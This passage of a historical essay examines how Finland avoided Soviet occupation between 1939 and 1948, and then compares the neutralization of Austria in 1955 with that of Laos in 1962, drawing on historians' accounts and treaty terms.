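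Stalin gave up on Kuusinen at the end of January and opened contacts with Helsinki through Sweden. Rentola thinks fear of Britain and France then forced him to make peace, since they were preparing to help Finland and planning to bomb the Soviet oil fields around Baku. The Finnish delegates in Moscow had little faith in this help, but it could still worry Stalin. The Allied threat probably hastened the peace and kept the terms from being worse. But the Finnish army's resistance was the more important cause, because the contacts through Sweden began before the Allies had agreed on an expedition, and the Allies would have had no war to join if Finland had collapsed in December.

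### Whether resistance saved Finland

Resistance helped Finland because the country could hold out long enough to inflict heavy losses on the Soviet Union and make Moscow worry about other powers. But the four cases do not show that resistance ensures a small state's survival, since Poland had already fought with a much larger army than Finland's and still lost its independence.

The war still did not make Finland safe. Rentola says the Soviet Union put heavy pressure on Finland after the peace and planned another attack, which Stalin dropped when Hitler objected to a new war in the Baltic. Finland now relied on one dominant power for protection against another. In June 1941 it joined the German invasion of the Soviet Union to recover its lost land, and fought until it made peace in September 1944. Almost 100,000 Finnish soldiers died between 1939 and 1945, but only about 2,000 civilians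 did, because no foreign army overran the country.

The Baltic states avoided war in 1939, but the Soviet annexation, a German occupation from 1941 and the return of the Red Army killed or displaced hundreds of thousands of their people. They regained independence only in 1991. Päts was wrong about what the pact would bring, but he may have been right that fighting would have been worse for Estonia. If the Baltic states had fought in October 1939, they would probably have been defeated, as Poland was. ICDS concludes that large-scale armed resistance was hopeless by June 1940.

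ICDS suggests that a show of defence, or a joint appeal to the League, might still have made a Soviet attack more politically damaging for Moscow. Finland's example gives this limited support, since the League's condemnation and public sympathy abroad brought it supplies and volunteers, but not enough to prevent defeat. The Baltic states kept their legal claim to independence without fighting, because the United States refused to recognise the annexation. Their governments could have prepared successors abroad, as some of their diplomats urged, but did not do so because they hoped that Germany would eventually remove the Soviet bases and did not want to offend either power.

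### What earlier concessions might have achieved

Finland had an earlier chance to settle in the spring of 1939, when the Soviet Union asked to lease a few islands in the Gulf of Finland. Finland refused, although Mannerheim advised accepting. Leasing the islands would have done Finland little harm, but Stalin could have reopened the deal in October, after the pact with Germany gave him a freer hand, just as he set aside his other treaties.

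A settlement in November 1939 is more plausible. It could have saved Viipuri and thousands of lives, and might have kept Finland out of the German invasion in 1941. The main argument against it is the annexation of the Baltic states, but a Soviet base at Hanko would have been much less dangerous than the bases in Estonia. The Hanko garrison of 4,000 or 5,000 men would have been less than 2 per cent of the size of the army Finland mobilised, while the garrison allowed in Estonia outnumbered that country's peacetime army.

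After the Winter War, Finland had a Soviet base at Hanko and had lost its old defensive line on the Karelian Isthmus, which was worse than anything Moscow had proposed in November 1939. The Soviet Union still did not annex Finland in the summer of 1940. By then, though, Stalin knew how heavy the losses from invading Finland were, which he would not have known without the war.

The least dangerous bargain would have been to offer the islands near Hanko along with the border Finland had already proposed on the Isthmus. This would have given the Soviet navy its base and left the main Finnish defences intact. Finland was probably wrong not to explore it. Stalin might not have agreed, because he was still insisting on Koivisto when the talks ended.

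## Finland's settlement with the Soviet Union after 1944

In September 1944 Finland left its second war against the Soviet Union, having fought beside Germany for three years and lost. The Red Army occupied Romania and Hungary, which had also fought beside Germany, but not Finland. The historian Kimmo Rentola points out that Helsinki, London and Moscow were the only capitals of European belligerents to avoid foreign occupation. In 1948 Stalin asked Finland for a military treaty like the ones he had just concluded with Hungary and Romania, but the Finns negotiated a looser one.

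### Why the Red Army stopped

Stalin's terms for Finland kept changing in 1944. At Tehran in December 1943, he had told his allies that he would accept a conditional peace. In March 1944 his foreign minister, Molotov, gave the Finns seven conditions, which their government and parliament rejected. Using Soviet archives, Rentola found in the article *Stalin, Mannerheim ja Suomen rauhanehdot 1944* that officials in Moscow had also drafted harsher terms that neither the Finns nor the British saw.

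| | Offered in March | Secret draft, April | Secret draft, July | Signed on 19 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border | 1940 line, and Petsamo in the Arctic | Also the Lappeenranta–Imatra area | Moved west to the river Kymi and Lake Saimaa | 1940 line, and Petsamo |
| Bases | None (Hanko given up) | Porkkala and islands off Helsinki and Kotka | Porkkala, Hanko and Kotka | Porkkala |
| Reparations | $600 million | $600 million | $800 million | $300 million |
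| Right to occupy Finnish towns | No | No | Helsinki and several others, until Germany's defeat | No |

On 10 June the Red Army attacked on the Karelian Isthmus, and within ten days it had reached Viipuri. When Finland asked for terms, Molotov replied that the Finns must first declare in writing that they were ready to surrender. Swedish go-betweens had told the Soviet legation in Stockholm that Finland would accept peace on any conditions, and Rentola thinks such reports led Moscow to overestimate the panic in Helsinki. On 26 June a Soviet commission sent the foreign ministry a 56-point plan for an occupied Finland.

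That same day President Risto Ryti promised Hitler in writing that Finland would not make a separate peace. German weapons arrived, the Finnish army stopped the offensive north-east of Viipuri, and on 3 July *Pravda* dismissed talk of unconditional surrender as a German rumour. Ryti resigned in August. His successor, Marshal Mannerheim, treated the promise as binding only on Ryti and opened peace talks.

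The harshest Soviet border demand, which would have displaced about 250,000 more people, dates from 21 July. The front had settled by then, so stopping the offensive had not yet saved Finland from a ruinous peace. Rentola has no record of Stalin explaining why he dropped the demand, and infers the reasons from who received the concessions, the Western Allies and Mannerheim.

Britain wanted Finnish timber for itself and objected to the size of the reparations, which Stalin then halved. Soviet intelligence had also obtained an American policy paper from May, which accepted that Soviet interests would dominate in Finland but favoured the country keeping its independence and form of government. Stalin was already quarrelling with his allies over Poland while negotiating with them about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and another quarrel, over Finland, would have gained him little.

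The military reasons were at least as strong. In early August the Finns destroyed two attacking Soviet divisions at Ilomantsi, so Stalin would have needed reinforcements to reach the Kymi. After the Allied landings in Normandy, he wanted those troops for the advance on Berlin. Finland also timed its exit well. As Rentola tells Moore, it had to leave the war once Germany was too weak to retaliate but before the Soviet Union was strong enough to conquer it.

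### What the armistice required

Finland lost the Karelian Isthmus again, along with Petsamo, which had nickel mines and an Arctic port. It leased the Soviet Union a naval base at Porkkala, within artillery range of Helsinki, for fifty years, replacing the earlier lease of Hanko. It also had to lend airfields for the war against Germany, and to disarm the German troops still in the country and hand them over, as Finland 100's *Important dates* records. Most of those troops were in the far north and refused to surrender. Finland fought its former partner there until the spring of 1945, and the retreating Germans burned much of Lapland.

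A Soviet-dominated Allied Control Commission supervised all this until September 1947. Time's *Finland Hard Terms* reported that its first eleven members were all Russians, and its chairman was Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's closest associates. Finland had to legalise its Communist Party and put eight wartime leaders on trial, including Ryti, who went to prison. The 1947 peace treaty confirmed the armistice terms and limited the army to 34,400 men.

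Finland paid the reparations in goods, over eight years instead of the original six. The payments took more than 2 per cent of national output a year, according to Country Studies, a series of handbooks from the US Library of Congress. About two-thirds of the goods were ships, machinery and other metal products. Finland had made few of these before the war, but it later exported such products for profit. Paying on time also denied Moscow a pretext for intervening.

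### The treaty of 1948

Stalin proposed the treaty on 22 February 1948, three days before the communists completed their takeover in Czechoslovakia. In his *Letter to the State President of Finland, Paasikivi* (1948), he offered a pact against German aggression "like the Hungarian-Soviet and Rumanian-Soviet treaties". Paasikivi, who was now president, had spent months avoiding an invitation to Moscow, having negotiated there in 1939. He was 77 and said he was too old to travel, so he sent a delegation. He stayed in Helsinki so that the Soviet leaders could not press him in person and the delegates had to refer every decision back to him.

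The Finns already had an alternative, a treaty Mannerheim had drafted in January 1945 that allowed Soviet help only against an attack on Finland, or on the Soviet Union through Finland. According to mannerheim.fi, Stalin did not want to continue the discussion before the general peace treaties. On 26 March 1948 Molotov agreed to work from a Finnish draft based on the same idea, and the two sides signed the treaty on 6 April.

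Article 1 applied if Germany, or a state allied with Germany, attacked Finland or attacked the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. Finland then had to fight with all its forces, but only within its own borders. The Soviet Union would help if necessary, on terms the two governments agreed. Finland had no duty to act if Germany attacked the Soviet Union through Poland. Paasikivi told the Finns on 9 April that repelling an attack through Finland was primarily a Finnish responsibility and "only secondarily" a Soviet one (Korhonen 1973, *Treaty of Friendship, Cooperation and Mutual Assistance*).

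Article 2 required consultations once the threat of an attack had been established, but it did not specify who would establish it. In April 1948 a Finnish spokesman said that the two countries would decide this by negotiation, according to Papers Past's *Finns Conclude Defence Pact with Russia*. On that reading Finland could deny that a threat existed. But a Soviet request for consultations would be alarming in itself, as the Finns found in 1961, the only time Moscow made one.

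Germany was under occupation in 1948 and had no allies. When West Germany joined NATO in 1955, the clause on Germany's allies came to cover the whole alliance, including Norway, which borders Finland.

The preamble to the 1948 Finno-Soviet treaty mentions Finland's desire to stay outside the conflicts of the great powers. Holmila and Ahonen (2022), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, interpret this as recognition of Finnish neutrality, which overstates it. The preamble does not contain the word "neutrality", and Holmila and Ahonen also write that the Soviet Union did not truly regard Finland as neutral until at least the late 1970s. Finland also had a Soviet base on its territory and had accepted that it might have to fight alongside Soviet forces on its own soil, both incompatible with permanent neutrality. The preamble was still useful to Finnish diplomats, who could cite a text that Moscow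 had signed.

| | Finland | Hungary and Romania |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty to fight arose | Germany or its ally attacked Finland, or the Soviet Union through Finland | The Soviet Union was at war with Germany or a state that had joined German aggression |
| Where the country had to fight | On its own territory | Anywhere |
| Military help | If necessary, by agreement | Immediate, by all available means |
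| When governments consulted | When a threat of such an attack was established | On all important international questions affecting both |
| Length | 10 years | 20 years |

Korhonen, who was a senior official in the Finnish foreign ministry, adds that the Soviet Union's treaties with its allies included a duty to defend socialism. That was true by 1973, but the Hungarian and Romanian treaties of 1948, like Finland's, were directed against Germany. The important differences were that Finland did not have to send soldiers abroad or consult Moscow about its foreign policy in general.

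### The coup scare

Soviet leaders had a second plan in case Paasikivi refused, according to Rentola's essay *YYA and the fear of a coup in spring 1948* on the president's memorial site, jkpaasikivi.fi. Early in 1948 they told the Finnish communists to win a parliamentary majority of 101 seats with their allies. The communists' electoral alliance had 51 seats at the time. Hertta Kuusinen, one of the party's leaders, answered that "at this rate it will take a hundred years".

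A memorandum drafted with Soviet intelligence proposed a faster method, already used in Hungary. The communist-controlled State Police would accuse the party's opponents of plotting with the West and arrest them. The communists would then take over the government and hold a rigged election. Two Social Democrats headed the arrest list.

On 9 March the communist interior minister, Yrjö Leino, hinted at such operations to the commander of the armed forces, Aarne Sihvo. Moscow already suspected Leino of nationalism and had told the party to remove him. Paasikivi brought troops to Helsinki, and the precautions peaked on the night before parliament debated the treaty in late April, but no coup took place.

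According to Country Studies, it is unclear whether a coup was imminent. Rentola's evidence shows that Moscow had prepared for one, but not that anyone ordered it. Una Bergmane, reviewing Rentola's book in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, reports that he thinks an attempt would have been highly probable if Finland had refused the treaty. Rentola also believes that the communists could not have taken power without substantial military action, which Stalin was unwilling to order, so an attempt might well have failed. The communists' alliance fell to 38 seats in the July election, left the government and did not return until 1966.

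### What Finland gave up and what it kept

Finland turned down Marshall Plan aid in 1947, while the control commission was still in Helsinki. It did borrow more than $100 million from the US Export-Import Bank, which helped it rebuild and pay the reparations on time. Article 4 of the 1948 treaty barred it from joining an alliance directed against the Soviet Union, so it stayed out of NATO when Norway and Denmark joined in 1949. Bergmane regards such adjustments as a real loss of sovereignty, and she is right, because a government that can refuse aid or an alliance from only one side is not choosing freely.

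In return Finland kept competitive elections, private industry and an army under its own command. According to Holmila and Ahonen, the Finns took the treaty to mean that they would defend their territory against any attacker, including one from the east. *"Finlandization" in Action* (Ekedahl, 1972), a study for the CIA, notes that Finland stayed outside the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, and that the communists never gained lasting control of its army or police. Ekedahl considers the absence of Soviet troops the most important difference between Finland and eastern Europe.

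This had become fully true only in January 1956, when the Soviet Union gave back Porkkala 38 years early. The offer came from Stalin's successors, who had just agreed to leave Austria and were calling on the United States to give up its foreign bases. Coastal guns also mattered less now that there were jet bombers and missiles. In exchange, Finland extended the 1948 treaty by twenty years, well before it expired. The Soviet Union gave up a base of declining value and retained Finland's promise not to let an enemy through. Finland gained much more, because a foreign garrison near the capital had made its claim to neutrality hard to believe.

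Finland also had to balance its trade relations between East and West. It sold much of its paper and timber in western Europe, and when Britain and Denmark joined the European Economic Community (EEC) in 1973, Finnish exporters faced new tariffs there. Moscow disliked the EEC and had helped stop a Nordic customs union in 1970. Finland therefore signed a cooperation agreement with Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, in May 1973 and a free trade agreement with the EEC that October.

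Western critics saw Finland's agreement with Comecon as submission. Holmila and Ahonen call it a token gesture, and the terms support this view, since only the agreement with the EEC removed tariffs. Finland had needed some form of Soviet consent, but it got access to the EEC, the more important market. It had balanced its purchases of nuclear reactors in a similar way. In 1969 the government overruled a power company that wanted West German or American reactors and ordered two from the Soviet Union as part of a wider trade deal. Finland bought the next two from Sweden.

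Finland renewed the 1948 treaty again in 1970 and 1983. Kansikas (2017), in *Dismantling the Soviet Security System*, treats the treaty as part of the system that held the Soviet sphere of influence together. Finland left that sphere only as the Soviet Union was breaking up.

### Why Finland did not become a satellite

Finland's resistance in the summer of 1944 is the easiest cause of the settlement to isolate. Moscow demanded surrender when it thought Finland was collapsing, and withdrew the demand within days of seeing the Finns fight on. Soviet priorities elsewhere also mattered because they left Stalin with no more troops to spare for Finland, though he would not have needed more if the Finnish army had broken.

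The lack of an occupying army made Finland harder to take over than Hungary or Romania, but it does not fully explain why Finland avoided the communist takeover that Czechoslovakia underwent in 1948, because Soviet troops had left Czechoslovakia in 1945. The Czechoslovak communists were much stronger than the Finnish ones, having won 38 per cent of the vote in 1946, while the Finnish communists' alliance held about a quarter of the seats in parliament. President Edvard Beneš also gave way to the communists, whereas Paasikivi used the army to guard Helsinki.

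It is harder to tell how much the memory of the war restrained Stalin in 1948. It had stayed with him at least until October 1944, when he complained to Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, that the Polish prime minister was so stubborn he must be of Finnish descent. Paasikivi relied on the same memory in 1948 when he told communist members of parliament that the Soviet Union would first have to kill "half a million Finns and me". But according to Bergmane's review, by 1948 Stalin regretted not having occupied Finland in 1944.

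The evidence about Sweden is also thin. In April 1944 Soviet officials dropped a demand for a base on the Åland islands, between Finland and Sweden, and Rentola thinks they did so to keep Sweden calm. Yet the July draft would have let Soviet troops occupy the same islands until Germany's defeat. In 1948 Stalin had reason to fear that a takeover in Finland would push Sweden towards the West. But Britain, France and the Benelux countries had also signed a defence pact on 17 March, nine days before Molotov accepted the Finnish draft, and Stalin's disputes over Germany and with Yugoslavia were getting worse. All of these were reasons to settle quickly with Finland, and they came too close together to show which mattered most.

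Finnish diplomacy explains the wording of the treaty better than it explains Stalin's willingness to sign. Mannerheim's draft three years earlier had already limited Finland's military obligations to its own territory, a limit that neither Hungary nor Romania obtained. But Soviet intelligence had learned that two leading Finnish generals, Erik Heinrichs and Oskar Enckell, expected Finland to have to side with the Soviet Union in a major war. Rentola thinks this influenced Stalin more than anything else the intelligence services told him about Finland's position. If Stalin believed the generals, he could accept a weaker treaty without expecting to lose much.

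Paasikivi's delays helped because Stalin's position became more difficult between January and March 1948. Paasikivi could not have foreseen this when he began stalling in the autumn of 1947. If the Western powers had reacted more slowly to the takeover in Prague, the same delays might have led Stalin to try a coup in Finland.

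## Neutrality agreed by the great powers in Austria and Laos, 1955 to 1975

The Soviet Union withdrew its army from eastern Austria in 1955, a few months before it handed Porkkala back to Finland. The United States, Britain and France withdrew theirs from the rest of the country, and Austria became permanently neutral. It has stayed out of every war since. In 1962 fourteen governments signed an agreement to neutralize Laos, a small kingdom between Thailand and Vietnam. North Vietnam kept most of its troops there, the United States bombed the country for nine years, and a communist movement took power in 1975.

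### Austria under four armies

Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. In the Moscow Declaration of 1943, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union called Austria Hitler's first victim and said they wanted to see it independent again. After the war, these three powers and France split the country into four occupation zones. They shared Vienna, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. *From Non-alignment to Neutrality* (Gehler 2005) explains that the Allies regarded Austria as neither a defeated enemy nor an ally. They therefore set out to negotiate a "state treaty" with it instead of a peace treaty. The talks began in 1947 and lasted eight years.

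Like Germany, Austria was divided into occupation zones, but it had a single government. Voters elected a national parliament in November 1945, and the communists won only 4 of its 165 seats. From 1946 most Austrian laws took effect unless all four occupiers objected, so the Soviet Union could not block them alone. The whole country, including the Soviet zone, received American aid under the Marshall Plan.

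After Stalin died in March 1953, the new chancellor, Julius Raab, began to seek better relations with Moscow. In June his foreign minister, Karl Gruber, asked the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, to find out whether the Soviet Union would leave Austria in return for neutrality. In Gehler's account, Gruber wanted Austria only to stay out of military alliances and thought that Swiss neutrality went too far. He also disliked Finland's arrangement, because it bound that country by treaty to another power.

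Austria was already leaning westwards. With American help, it secretly armed a force in the western zones, and this force had 6,500 men by the end of 1955. Gehler argues that the Austrians kept the build-up slow to avoid a break with Moscow, and also used it to gently press Moscow to conclude the treaty.

### Why Moscow changed course

At a conference in Berlin early in 1954, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, insisted that troops stay in Austria until there was a peace treaty with Germany. The Western powers had offered to sign the Austrian treaty with every Soviet amendment, as the British prime minister later reminded the Commons (Hansard, 1955), so the wording was no longer the obstacle. Moscow was holding on to Austria to influence events in Germany, where the West planned to rearm the Federal Republic and bring it into NATO.

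On 8 February 1955 Molotov announced that an Austrian treaty need not wait for a German one. The agreements on West German rearmament were then close to ratification. According to Bischof's *The Anglo-American Powers and Austrian Neutrality, 1953–1955* (1992), President Eisenhower saw Germany "as the real target" of the Soviet move. A neutral and reunited Austria might persuade West Germans that they could have the same if they stayed out of NATO.

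That may explain the speech, but it cannot explain the signature. West Germany joined NATO in early May, and the Soviet Union signed the Austrian treaty on 15 May anyway. By then it had other reasons to want the deal:

- **The Alps.** A French foreign ministry note of 12 April, quoted by Gehler, pointed out that a neutral Austria, next to neutral Switzerland, would cut NATO's supply lines between West Germany and Italy.
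- **Partition.** Country Studies notes that each side feared the other was about to absorb its part of Austria into its own bloc. For Moscow that would have meant keeping the poorer east while NATO gained the Alpine west.
- **Reputation.** Cronin (2016), in *Neutralization as a Sustainable Approach to Afghanistan*, adds that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, expected the new attitude to neutrality to go down well in Asia and the Arab world.

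The Soviet Union could also now leave Austria and still justify keeping its garrisons in Hungary and Romania. It had justified them as protection for its supply lines to Austria, but the Warsaw Pact, signed the day before the Austrian treaty, gave it another justification.

### From the Moscow Memorandum to the neutrality law

Raab took a delegation to Moscow in April, and the remaining steps followed within eight months.

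1. **15 April.** In the Moscow Memorandum, the Austrian delegates promised that their government would declare permanent neutrality "of the type maintained by Switzerland". The Soviet side made large economic concessions. Austria would buy back the firms and oil fields that the Soviet Union had seized as German property, paying $150 million in goods and 10 million tons of oil.
2. **15 May.** The foreign ministers of Austria and the four powers signed the State Treaty in Vienna. It forbade union with Germany and bound the powers to respect Austria's independence and territory. The Soviet Union had dropped its demand for a limit on the size of the Austrian army.
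3. **27 July.** The treaty came into force, and the occupiers had ninety days to leave.
4. **26 October.** With the ninety days over, the Austrian parliament passed a constitutional law on neutrality. In it Austria undertook never to join a military alliance or allow foreign bases, and to defend its neutrality with all the means at its disposal.
5. **14 November.** Austria sent the law to other governments and asked them to recognise its neutrality. The United States did so on 6 December.

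The Soviet Union made neutrality on the Swiss model a condition, and Austria wanted it too. The United States also had reason to accept it, since Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had suggested Swiss neutrality to Molotov in Berlin. But American officials worried that West Germans would want to follow Austria, until Chancellor Konrad Adenauer assured Dulles that they would not.

### Neutral by its own law

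The State Treaty does not mention neutrality. If it had, any of the four powers could have called an Austrian decision it disliked a breach of the treaty and claimed a right to enforce the terms. Because neutrality was set out in an Austrian law, which declares that Austria adopted it of its own free will, the government in Vienna decided what neutrality required. Austria joined the United Nations in December 1955 and the Council of Europe soon afterwards, although Switzerland then belonged to neither.

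An Austrian law alone would not have bound other states. *Austria's Permanent Neutrality* (1956), an editorial comment in an American law journal, gives the example of Iceland, which declared itself permanently neutral in 1918 without any effect in international law. Recognition by other states made Austria's neutrality more than a domestic policy and harder to drop quietly, though lawyers have disagreed about whether Austria would need anyone's consent to drop it.

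Besides recognition, Austria had wanted all four powers to guarantee its territory. It welcomed such a guarantee in the Moscow Memorandum, and the Soviet Union was willing to take part. The Western governments objected that a guarantee could give Moscow an excuse to intervene, and the Soviet Union dropped the idea. Dulles told Eisenhower that Austria's wish was understandable but that the United States had made no commitment. The powers therefore had to respect Austria's territory but had no duty to defend it.

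The Western objection was sound. One of Belgium's guarantors had invaded it in 1914, and any Soviet force sent to defend Austria would have been hard to remove. In the autumn of 1956 Soviet troops crushed an uprising in neighbouring Hungary, and about 180,000 Hungarians fled into Austria. Moscow accused the Austrians of letting weapons through to the rebels. Had it been a guarantor, Moscow could have called this a breach of neutrality that it had a duty to correct. Austria sent its year-old army to the border with orders to disarm any soldiers who crossed, and opened the frontier area to foreign observers.

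Both sides broke the agreement in small ways. In July 1958, American aircraft on their way to the Middle East flew over Tyrol beyond what Austria had permitted, and Vienna protested. The United States had also left dozens of hidden arms depots in the country, which became public only in 1996. Neither side gained enough from these breaches to make the other abandon the agreement. But the two blocs never fought a war in central Europe, so nobody knows whether either would have stayed out of Austria during one.

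### Laos before the agreement

Laos had been a French protectorate, and the Geneva conference of 1954 confirmed its independence when it ended France's war in Indochina. The kingdom had fewer than three million people and borders with six countries, including both halves of divided Vietnam. By 1960 three factions were competing to govern it:

- **The Pathet Lao**, a communist movement that North Vietnam had armed and trained.
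- **The neutralists** under Prince Souvanna Phouma, who wanted to keep Laos out of the Cold War.
- **The right**, led by General Phoumi Nosavan, whose army the United States paid for.

In August 1960 a young neutralist officer, Kong Le, seized the capital, Vientiane. Phoumi retook it in December with American support. The neutralists then joined forces with the Pathet Lao, and Soviet aircraft flew in supplies for both.

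When John F. Kennedy became president the next month, some of his advisers wanted to send American troops. But Phoumi's army was losing, and Laos was hard to supply because it had no coast and few roads. Khrushchev had little interest in fighting there either. He reportedly told the American ambassador that Laos would fall into Soviet hands like a ripe apple, so there was no reason to take risks over it.

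A second Geneva conference opened in May 1961 and lasted fourteen months. In February 1962 the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, defined the aim as a government with a reasonable chance of staying neutral and independent, according to *The Unraveling of the 1962 Geneva Accord*. His conditions were that the big blocs agree on neutralization and on effective machinery to enforce it. The conference reached an agreement on neutralization but did not set up an effective way to enforce it.

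### What the governments signed in 1962

In the Declaration of 23 July 1962, Laos promised to join no alliance, allow no foreign bases, and let no country use its territory to interfere in another. The other thirteen governments, among them the United States, the Soviet Union, China and both Vietnams, promised to respect its neutrality and keep their troops out. If someone broke these promises, the signatories had to consult one another but had no duty to do anything more.

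The Protocol dealt with enforcement. All foreign troops, regular or irregular, had to leave by 7 October through agreed checkpoints. A commission of Indian, Canadian and Polish officials would observe the withdrawal and investigate any later violations. A majority of the three could open an investigation, but only if the Lao government requested it or agreed to it. A finding that someone had kept troops in Laos or brought them back had to be unanimous. Poland was an ally of the Soviet Union and Canada of the United States, so each bloc had a member on the commission that could veto a finding against it.

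The Lao government's agreement was no easier to obtain. Souvanna Phouma headed a cabinet of nineteen, with eleven posts for neutralists of various kinds and four each for the Pathet Lao and the right. The leaders of all three factions had to agree on any decision about defence, internal security or foreign affairs. The Pathet Lao could therefore stop the government from asking the commission to look for the North Vietnamese troops who were helping the Pathet Lao. Each faction also kept its own army and territory, and the plan to merge the three armies was never carried out.

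### How the agreement broke down

The commission counted 666 American military personnel and 40 North Vietnamese leaving Laos. In March 1970, President Richard Nixon said publicly that more than 6,000 North Vietnamese troops had stayed behind in 1962. Nixon was defending American policy, and other American estimates from the time were a little higher or lower, but no plausible estimate is close to 40. North Vietnam had never admitted to having combat troops in Laos, so it did not have to account for their withdrawal.

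Hanoi kept its soldiers in Laos mainly because of the Ho Chi Minh trail, a network of tracks and later roads through the country's eastern mountains. Since 1959 the trail had carried men and weapons from North Vietnam to the communist insurgents in the South, avoiding the short and heavily watched border between the two Vietnams. Cronin concludes that the 1962 agreement merely masked the trail, but it probably also helped Hanoi by removing the American advisers and making it awkward for the United States to send an army to block the route. American officers later nicknamed the trail the Averell Harriman Memorial Highway, after the head of the American delegation at Geneva.

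The coalition collapsed within a year. The neutralist army split, an assassin killed the foreign minister in April 1963, and the Pathet Lao ministers left Vientiane. Fighting resumed on the Plain of Jars, in the north.

The United States had withdrawn its uniformed advisers, but its Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept supporting an army of the Hmong, a people of the northern mountains. The Protocol allowed the Lao government to import arms for its own defence, but it did not allow foreign paramilitary advisers. The CIA programme was small at first, but as North Vietnam sent more troops, the agency expanded the Hmong army to tens of thousands of men. American aircraft began bombing Laos in 1964, both to support government forces in the north and to cut the trail. By 1973 they had dropped some two million tons of bombs, about as much as the United States dropped in all of the Second World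 War.

Washington kept most of this secret, with Souvanna Phouma's consent. At closed hearings in 1969, Senator Stuart Symington complained that "we are fighting a big war in Laos" and that the government was hiding it from the public and Congress. A few months later, Nixon put North Vietnamese strength in Laos at 67,000 and acknowledged that 1,040 Americans were working there for their government or its contractors, 320 of them as military advisers or trainers. That total excluded the bomber crews, who were based outside Laos.

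A ceasefire in February 1973 led to another coalition and another promise to withdraw foreign troops. After communist forces won in Cambodia and South Vietnam in April 1975, the Pathet Lao took over the rest of Laos and abolished the monarchy that December.

### Why Austria's neutrality lasted longer

| | Austria in 1955 | Laos in 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal unity | One elected government, with few communists in parliament | Three factions, each with an army and territory |
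| Control of borders | The government controlled the whole frontier once the occupiers left | North Vietnam and the Pathet Lao held most of the east |
| Value to a war next door | No war was under way | Main supply route to the war in South Vietnam |
| Checking withdrawal | Regular armies left known barracks by road and rail | Troops hid in forest that inspectors could not enter |
| Gain from cheating | Small, since returning troops would be seen and the other bloc could respond | Large for North Vietnam, and then for the United States in reply |

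The differences reinforced one another. A united Lao government could have invited inspectors to the eastern border, but North Vietnam would still have had a strong reason to keep them out. In terms of the earlier inequality, Laos was very valuable to Hanoi as a route for its army, taking it was easy because the Lao army was weak, and the other signatories had promised only to consult. Neutrality could not remove Hanoi's motive, just as it had not removed Germany's motive for crossing Belgium in 1914.

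Austria and Laos differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but comparing them with Cambodia helps somewhat. Cambodia had one government and one army under Prince Norodom Sihanouk, and passed a neutrality law in 1957. North Vietnam still set up bases and supply routes along Cambodia's eastern border, and American aircraft began bombing them heavily in 1969. A coup overthrew Sihanouk in 1970, and the war spread across the country. Cambodia was much more united than Laos in the early 1960s and still lost its neutrality, which suggests that the war in Vietnam would have overwhelmed a united Laos too, though perhaps later.

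### Conditions for neutralization

During the war in Laos, four American scholars studied whether neutralization could end the war in Vietnam. Their book, *Neutralization and World Politics* (Black, Falk, Knorr and Young, 1968), treats the preconditions for establishing neutrality separately from the problem of maintaining it, a distinction that fits both Austria and Laos well.

Neutrality by agreement can be established only if every outside power that could upset it prefers a neutral country to continued competition. In Austria the four occupiers were the only such powers, and by May 1955 all of them preferred neutrality. In Laos the United States and the Soviet Union did too, but North Vietnam, which had the most soldiers there, preferred an agreement that it could break. Harriman expected the Soviets to make North Vietnam comply. They either could not or did not try very hard, partly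 because they were competing with China for influence over North Vietnam.

Maintaining neutrality requires someone to notice violations and impose consequences for them. Austria could do much of this itself, and the armies of both blocs were close by. Laos relied on a commission that could not travel freely or reach a finding without unanimity. *Neutralisation Favoured*, a 1966 newspaper report, describes a study that four scholars wrote for the US Senate on neutralizing South Vietnam. The scholars warned that neutralization might not keep out covert or indirect aggression, and that such aggression might even become more likely to succeed.

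Cronin tests a longer list of conditions against thirteen attempts at neutralization since the fifteenth century. Cronin finds that the successful cases mostly had defensible terrain, economic value to their neighbours, strong defences, an enforceable guarantee and the support of their own people. Disputed borders did not matter much if negotiators dealt with them, and a history of domestic conflict made no difference.

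Austria fits most of this list. The failure in Laos also fits, since the country had weak defences, little trade and no enforceable guarantee. But Laos was mountainous and landlocked, which Cronin considers favourable. Cronin attributes the failure partly to its position on a peninsula, where no neutralization has succeeded. That is weak evidence because so few have been attempted on peninsulas, and the war in neighbouring Vietnam explains the failure better.

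A bigger problem is that Cronin classes Austria's guarantee as binding, although the United States had explicitly made no commitment to one. By Cronin's classification, and counting Belgium as a failure, neutralization succeeded in four of eight cases with a binding guarantee and in one of four without. (The thirteenth case, Turkmenistan, is undecided.) If Austria moves to the other group, the success rates are almost equal, at three of seven with a binding guarantee and two of five without. The cases are too few and too varied to prove that guarantees are useless, but they give little support to the claim that neutralization needs one.

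The finding about domestic conflict also depends on how Cronin classifies the cases. Cronin counts Austria as having such conflict because of unrest and two attempted coups, in 1947 and 1950. Many historians doubt that the 1950 strikes were a coup attempt, and they did not leave rival armies holding parts of the country. Switzerland's civil wars were mostly long over by the time it used neutrality to stay united. Old conflicts may do little harm, but an ongoing civil war gives outsiders local partners who will invite them in, and Laos is the only one of the thirteen cases where neutralization began during one.

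The evidence is strongest for popular support as a condition for successful neutrality. However, Austrians accepted Swiss-style neutrality to secure a Soviet withdrawal and got used to it later, so a government can probably build support for neutrality after adopting it if the policy works.

### What the powers gained from the Laos agreement

The agreement did have some value for the governments that negotiated it. Wehrle's study of Kennedy's and Harriman's diplomacy over Laos is titled *A Good, Bad Deal*. Cronin argues that the agreement took Laos out of the direct contest between Washington and Moscow, ended talk of sending American troops there, and let Kennedy appear as a peacemaker. Souvanna Phouma also became friendlier to the West.

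Events after 1962 partly support this. The United States never sent a large ground force into Laos. The Soviet Union kept its embassy in Vientiane and continued to recognise Souvanna Phouma's government while American aircraft bombed the government's enemies. Both superpowers found it useful to keep treating the agreement as if it were in force, because neither had to respond openly to the other side's actions.

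The agreement may not have been what prevented a confrontation. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both reluctant to fight over Laos before it was signed, and a bare ceasefire might have been enough. The agreement also put the United States at a military disadvantage, because it kept large American ground forces away from the Ho Chi Minh Trail, which bombing alone never closed. The secrecy that let the great powers avoid an open clash also kept the bombing out of public debate for years. Laotians suffered the heaviest losses, and unexploded bombs have killed or injured about 20,000 people in Laos since the fighting ended.

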